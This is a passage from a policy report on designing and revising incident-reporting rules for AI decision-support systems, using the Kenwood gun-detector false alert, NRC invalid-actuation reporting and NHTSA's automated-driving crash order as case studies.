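The OECD's 2025 common framework is a sensible starting point. Its criteria cover the event and its harm, the people affected, and the system's data, model and output. But it was designed for incidents, and a report of a malfunction that harmed nobody needs more detail about what the system did and how often. Six fields would supply most of that detail. The Kenwood alert, one of the best-documented false alarms of any AI system, shows how much of this information the public can currently learn.

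| Field | What to enter | Published accounts of the Kenwood alert |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model and software version, and the date of the last update | Not given |
| Cut-off | The score that triggers an alert, and the score in this case | Cut-off not given; an alleged rating of 90% |
| Expected output | What the system should have produced, and how anyone knows | No alert, since there was no gun |
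| Human response | Who saw the output, what they decided and when | Known almost minute by minute |
| Recurrence | Earlier failures with the same apparent cause | About 12 false alerts a day, according to the students' lawyer, without their causes |
| Denominator | The number of opportunities for the failure in the same period | About 7,000 cameras, but not the number of images or alerts that day |

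The human response is well documented because an inspector interviewed people and compared their accounts. Most of the gaps are in fields that only the provider can fill in. No single party could complete the form, so each event needs a reference number that lets the deployer and the provider add their parts separately. The deployer should send its part without waiting for the provider's, just as the AI Act accepts an incomplete first report.

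In the expected output field, the deployer should record for a null output when the silence began and ended, and whether the people who relied on the system knew about it. For an expert departure, the deployer should record the answers of the reviewers who judged the case blind, including any disagreement between them. As in a log of gunshot alerts, the form should allow "unresolved" as an answer and leave room for a later correction. If people must choose between true and false, some entries will be guesses, and anyone who calculates an error rate from them will be unable to tell which.

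## How reporting rules are revised

Whoever writes the first version of a reporting rule has no reports to learn from. They have to guess which failures matter, how common these are and how soon anyone needs to hear of them. The threshold they choose behaves much like the cut-off in a gun detector: a low one brings in reports that nobody can use, and a high one leaves failures unrecorded. Four signs suggest that the guess was wrong:

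- Many reports lead to no action.
- Failures that nobody reported come to light through the press, a lawsuit or a complaint.
- Several organisations report the same event.
- Reporters read a definition differently, so the same kind of event produces a report at one site and none at another.

A regulator can check whether reporters interpret the rules differently by sending several of them the same dozen written cases and measuring how far their answers agree beyond chance. The share of reports that lead to action is harder to interpret. A regulator may not act on any single report but still need all of them to calculate a failure rate, so it should count every report that somebody used, including for statistics. American nuclear plants and their regulator disagreed about this.

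### Invalid actuations at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have safety systems that start automatically, such as pumps that cool the reactor when its water runs low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such a start an invalid actuation if plant conditions did not require it and no operator deliberately started the system. A technician can cause one by dropping an electrical lead during a test. An invalid actuation is in effect a false alarm that a machine acts on, although no AI is involved.

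The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) required all commercial nuclear plants to follow the same rules for reporting events in writing. An early amendment exempted some invalid actuations. NRC staff expected this change to cut the industry's reporting burden by about 15%, but utilities wanted all invalid actuations exempted. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) eased the reporting requirement further but did not end it.

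| | Old rule | Rule from January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt telephone call | Within 4 hours | None |
| Later report | In writing, within 30 days | In writing or by telephone, within 60 days |
| Systems covered | "Any engineered safety feature" | Nine listed groups of systems |

An emergency shutdown of a running reactor remained an exception. Even if the signal was false, the plant had to call within four hours and report in writing.

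The NRC dropped the prompt call because an invalid actuation does not mean that anything is wrong with the reactor. It kept the later report because each invalid actuation is an unplanned test of the equipment. A pump that starts when staff have prepared for a test may not start when nobody expects it, so engineers compare the two kinds of start before they estimate the pump's reliability from all attempted starts, including those triggered by false alarms.

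Utilities replied that the NRC could get such data from a voluntary industry database. The NRC answered that the database did not separate invalid actuations from other events. Some commenters warned that the reports would alarm the public, but they gave no example, although plants had been reporting these events since 1983. Another said that the duty gave staff a reason to disable safety systems during maintenance, to avoid having an accidental start to report. The NRC replied that a telephone call within 60 days is too little work to tempt anyone to do this. The objection deserves more attention, given what staff on Guam did to stop nuisance alarms.

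The phrase "any engineered safety feature" had been interpreted differently from plant to plant, because which systems counted depended on each plant's own safety documents. Several plants did not count their emergency diesel generators, which matter greatly in an accident, while most counted fuel building ventilation, which matters much less. Most commenters wanted to go back to relying on those documents. The NRC instead put its list into the rule so that every plant would report the same kinds of events.

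The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2000) predicted that all the changes in the rule together would result in about 180 fewer telephone calls and 270 fewer written reports a year. A call took about 1.5 hours of staff time and a written report about 50 hours, so written reports would account for 98% of the 13,770 hours saved. A regulator can therefore greatly reduce the burden by accepting a shorter report while still requiring the event to be reported.

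The treatment of invalid actuations was still the same in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sought a much broader change in 2018, when it petitioned the NRC to end prompt notice of every event short of an emergency. The NRC agreed to consider the petition in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). An NRC staff paper, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), proposed dropping six of these notice requirements, including the call after a valid actuation. It estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million over the life of the rule and acknowledged that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. The NRC normally posts these notices online by the next business day, whereas a written report can take 60 days.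 One staff member formally dissented, partly because the change would reduce openness.

The NRC has since merged this plan into a larger overhaul. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a presidential order of May 2025 gave the agency 18 months to revise its regulations. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the proposal covering non-emergency reports came out in September 2026, with 30 days for comments.

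### The US order on automated-driving crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has revised its reporting rule for automated driving several times. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive by themselves, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays engaged. Neither is decision support, but the order is included here because few other reporting rules for AI have been through several versions.

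NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and amended it about six weeks later. Under the August version, a company had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update after ten days, according to the law firm Buchalter (2023). The time limit began when the company heard of the crash from any source, even if nobody had verified the information. The May 2023 version gave companies five days to report less serious crashes, redefined when a system counts as "engaged" and clarified what counts as notice, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

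The largest revision took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons. Each of its changes saved work, but most also removed information.

| Change in June 2025 | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes | Companies no longer need staff on call every weekend | Earlier notice, although NHTSA often took several days to follow up |
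| A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable | Fewer reports of crashes without injuries | Crashes that disable a car but hurt nobody |
| Some minor crashes of automated driving systems drop out | Fewer reports of scrapes | Low-speed collisions that might reveal odd braking |
| One company reports each crash, unless another has materially different information | Fewer confusing duplicates | A second account that could help to estimate how many crashes go unreported |
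| Companies with no crashes need not file a monthly report | Up to 12 fewer filings a year for each company | A way to tell "no crashes" from "no reporting" |

Minor crashes no longer have to be reported if another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage probably did not exceed $1,000. A crash also used to count as serious if it "involved" a pedestrian or cyclist, but now the car has to strike them. A cyclist who swerves, falls and walks away may therefore no longer appear in the data.

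NHTSA's reason for ending the one-day deadline is convincing, because a fast report is of little use if nobody reads it quickly. The agency also says companies usually contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The tow-away change is harder to defend, because a car that needs towing has had a substantial crash, and luck may determine whether anyone was hurt. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised the change and said the priority should be to strengthen the programme, not scale it back.

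NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year under the revised reporting rules, including updates. It estimates that they will take 19,208 hours a year, down 39% from 31,319. Part of that fall comes from better estimates and more experienced staff, so it does not measure how many reports the revision removed.

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for three years. It received 14, including comments from Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers. Most commenters supported the extension but wanted changes, for instance to the definitions of "notice" and "crash". NHTSA decided to leave the order as it was.

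### Comparing figures across a change

After a revision like this one, the new totals are not directly comparable with the old ones. Suppose a carmaker reported 100 driver-assistance crashes in the last year of the old rule, 30 of them only because a vehicle was towed. If crashes of every kind then rise by 20%, the carmaker will file 84 reports under the new rule, and its system will seem 16% safer.

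When every crash that meets one definition also meets the other, an analyst can make the totals comparable by removing crashes that meet only the broader definition. Without the 30 tow-away cases, the old total is 70, so the true rise, from 70 to 84, is 20%. This works only if the old reports include the reason each crash qualified. The analyst still cannot continue the old series, because nobody now reports the crashes that the new definition excludes. A change to a word such as "engaged" is harder to correct for, since it may add some crashes and remove others.

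When a definition changes, counts can be kept comparable by using the old and new definitions side by side for a period. Reporters record whether each event meets the old definition, the new one or both. If 70 of 100 crashes that meet the old definition also meet the new one, a later total of 84 under the new definition corresponds to about 120 under the old one. The 70% estimate is uncertain by about nine percentage points with 100 crashes and about three with 1,000, so small reporters would have to pool their figures.

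NHTSA replaced the old version of its crash reporting rule with the new one on a single day. It could have asked the companies that make driver assistance systems, 43 of which it expects to report, for a monthly count of crashes that would have qualified under the old version only because a vehicle was towed. That would have let it measure the effect of the change without requiring companies to file every report twice.

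After 2001, the NRC's list of systems made it easier to compare plants with one another, because all of them reported on the same systems. But it became harder to compare one plant's totals from before and after the change, since the plant might have started reporting on diesel generators and stopped reporting on ventilation fans.

Categories cause the same difficulty as thresholds. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme for sorting incidents by technology, if written before transformers (the design behind today's language models) existed, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories often would keep them useful but break comparisons over time. A register can avoid some of this problem by storing a plain description of each event, which lets people reclassify old cases.

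When a reporting threshold depends on an expected rate, the provider should also keep the original rate on file. In the earlier example, a gun detector's false alarms rise by 20% a year. If the provider updates the expected rate each year, none of the first five rises exceeds three standard deviations, a common trigger for an investigation. But the second year's total of about 150 is already 4.5 standard deviations above the original rate of two a week, or 104 a year. The provider may have good reasons to update the rate, such as a school doubling its cameras, but it should report the comparison with both rates.

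### Statute, regulation, guidance or standard

How quickly anyone can correct a threshold depends on where lawmakers have put it.

| Level | What suits it | An example of its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The duty to report, protection for reporters, and the power to set thresholds | EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties within a year of the proposal |
| Regulation | The list of reportable events and the deadlines | The NRC's 2000 revision took 30 months from first notice to taking effect |
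| Agency order | Thresholds for a technology that changes quickly | NHTSA amended its first order after about six weeks |
| Guidance | Worked examples and borderline cases | The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents still appears to be a draft after 14 months |
| Technical standard | Log formats and methods of counting | EEMUA has revised its alarm guide three times in 25 years |

In these examples, guidance is not consistently faster than legislation, contrary to the usual assumption. A legislature facing a deadline can act quickly, and an agency without one can leave guidance unfinished. An agency can issue an order quickly because a statute has already given it the power to demand reports. It can remove a reporting duty just as quickly, which is a reason to keep the basic duty in the statute.

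Guidance can help explain a reporting rule, but the two have to match. One commenter told the NRC that plants should not need a guidance document of more than 100 pages to understand a rule. The NRC answered, correctly, that no rule can be precise enough for every situation. Before 2001, however, the rule referred to "any" safety feature while the guidance listed particular ones, and the NRC concluded that keeping this arrangement would invite varying interpretations.

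Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to assess its guidance on serious incidents regularly, but sets no date. The Commission could use such a review to add examples or change its interpretation of "large scale". It could not make near misses reportable, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident requires harm.

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires a general evaluation of the Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Since the duties for uses such as policing and credit scoring start only in December 2027, the first evaluation can draw on at most 20 months of reports. If a bad threshold is left in place then, the next general evaluation that could correct it is due in 2033. The same article also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, so school gun detectors could be added sooner.

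For decision-support systems, the statute should establish the duty to report and the protection for staff, and should let a regulator set the list of urgent events and the numerical triggers by order. The method of counting false alarms should be in a technical standard because providers have to build it into their software.

### A procedure for revising a threshold

A regulator could revise its thresholds in five steps:

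1. It tests the draft wording on past cases. Several people apply it separately, and any case on which they disagree shows where the wording is unclear.
2. It runs a pilot with a few deployers, who record events under the old and new wording together.
3. It publishes how many reports it received, how many it used and for what, and how many failures it learned of in some other way.
4. It reviews the threshold on a date fixed in advance.
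5. After a serious failure that the rule did not cover, it widens the rule at once and checks the change at the next review.

Checking a draft rule against past cases reveals gaps with little effort. For example, the blocked altitude warning on Guam and the school trial at Hempfield would each show whether a draft is too narrow. The 2026 stress test similarly applied its criteria to ten cases.

A pilot program tests routine counts better than it tests the reporting of urgent events. Suppose 20 school districts take part for three months, each with 2,160 false gun alerts a year. Together they will produce about 10,800 false alerts in that time, enough to show whether staff can keep the log. If one false alert in 2,000 brings armed police, only five or six such responses will occur, too few to show much about how well the list of urgent events is worded.

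A fixed date for reviewing reporting rules matters because regulators can otherwise put the review off for more urgent work. US agencies already have such a deadline because the White House budget office approves compulsory data collections, such as NHTSA's, for only three years at a time. The 2026 extension left NHTSA's rules unchanged but required the agency to publish its estimates and answer its critics.

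A review date is safer than an expiry date, because the duty to report continues if an agency misses a review, whereas reports stop if it fails to renew an expiring rule. The NRC (2025) proposed conditional expiry dates for some of its regulations and completed that rule in January 2026. Expiry dates do suit the emergency additions in step five, because a regulator under pressure after a shooting may demand reports of things that turn out not to matter. The regulator could let each addition lapse after a year unless the published counts justify keeping it.

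Tightening reporting rules should be quicker than loosening them because an unwise exemption is harder to detect than an unnecessary duty. When a duty is unnecessary, the reports go unused and the people who have to write them will complain, but an unwise exemption removes the reports that would have shown it was a mistake.

### Burden and lobbying

Frequent revision also takes up staff time. The NRC estimated that each reactor's staff would spend about 200 hours on new procedures and training, then save 132 hours a year. The savings would offset the initial work after about 18 months, so yearly revisions of that size would take more time than they saved. Small deployers are worse off because they have nobody whose job is to follow rule changes.

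Most of the burden of changing a reporting rule falls on the people who have to relearn it. If the provider's software does the counting, a new numerical trigger may need only a software update, and staff can keep recording what the camera filmed. A regulator could therefore adjust numbers every year but change wording only about every three years, except in emergencies.

Lobbying is the more serious objection, since every revision gives companies another chance to ask to report less. Utilities sent 24 of the 27 letters on the NRC's proposal, their organisations sent two, and a state agency sent one. Passers-by whom the police stop because of a false match are unlikely to write such letters, and many will not know that a consultation exists.

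Lobbyists would still seek changes if the rule were left alone. The Nuclear Energy Institute sent its petition almost 18 years after the 2000 revision. Industry does not always succeed, and the NRC kept the reports on invalid actuations although most commenters opposed them. It could keep them because it could explain how it used them, which gives regulators a practical reason to publish that information before anyone asks for an exemption. A company that still wants a narrower definition could apply both definitions for a year and show the regulator exactly which events would no longer be reported.
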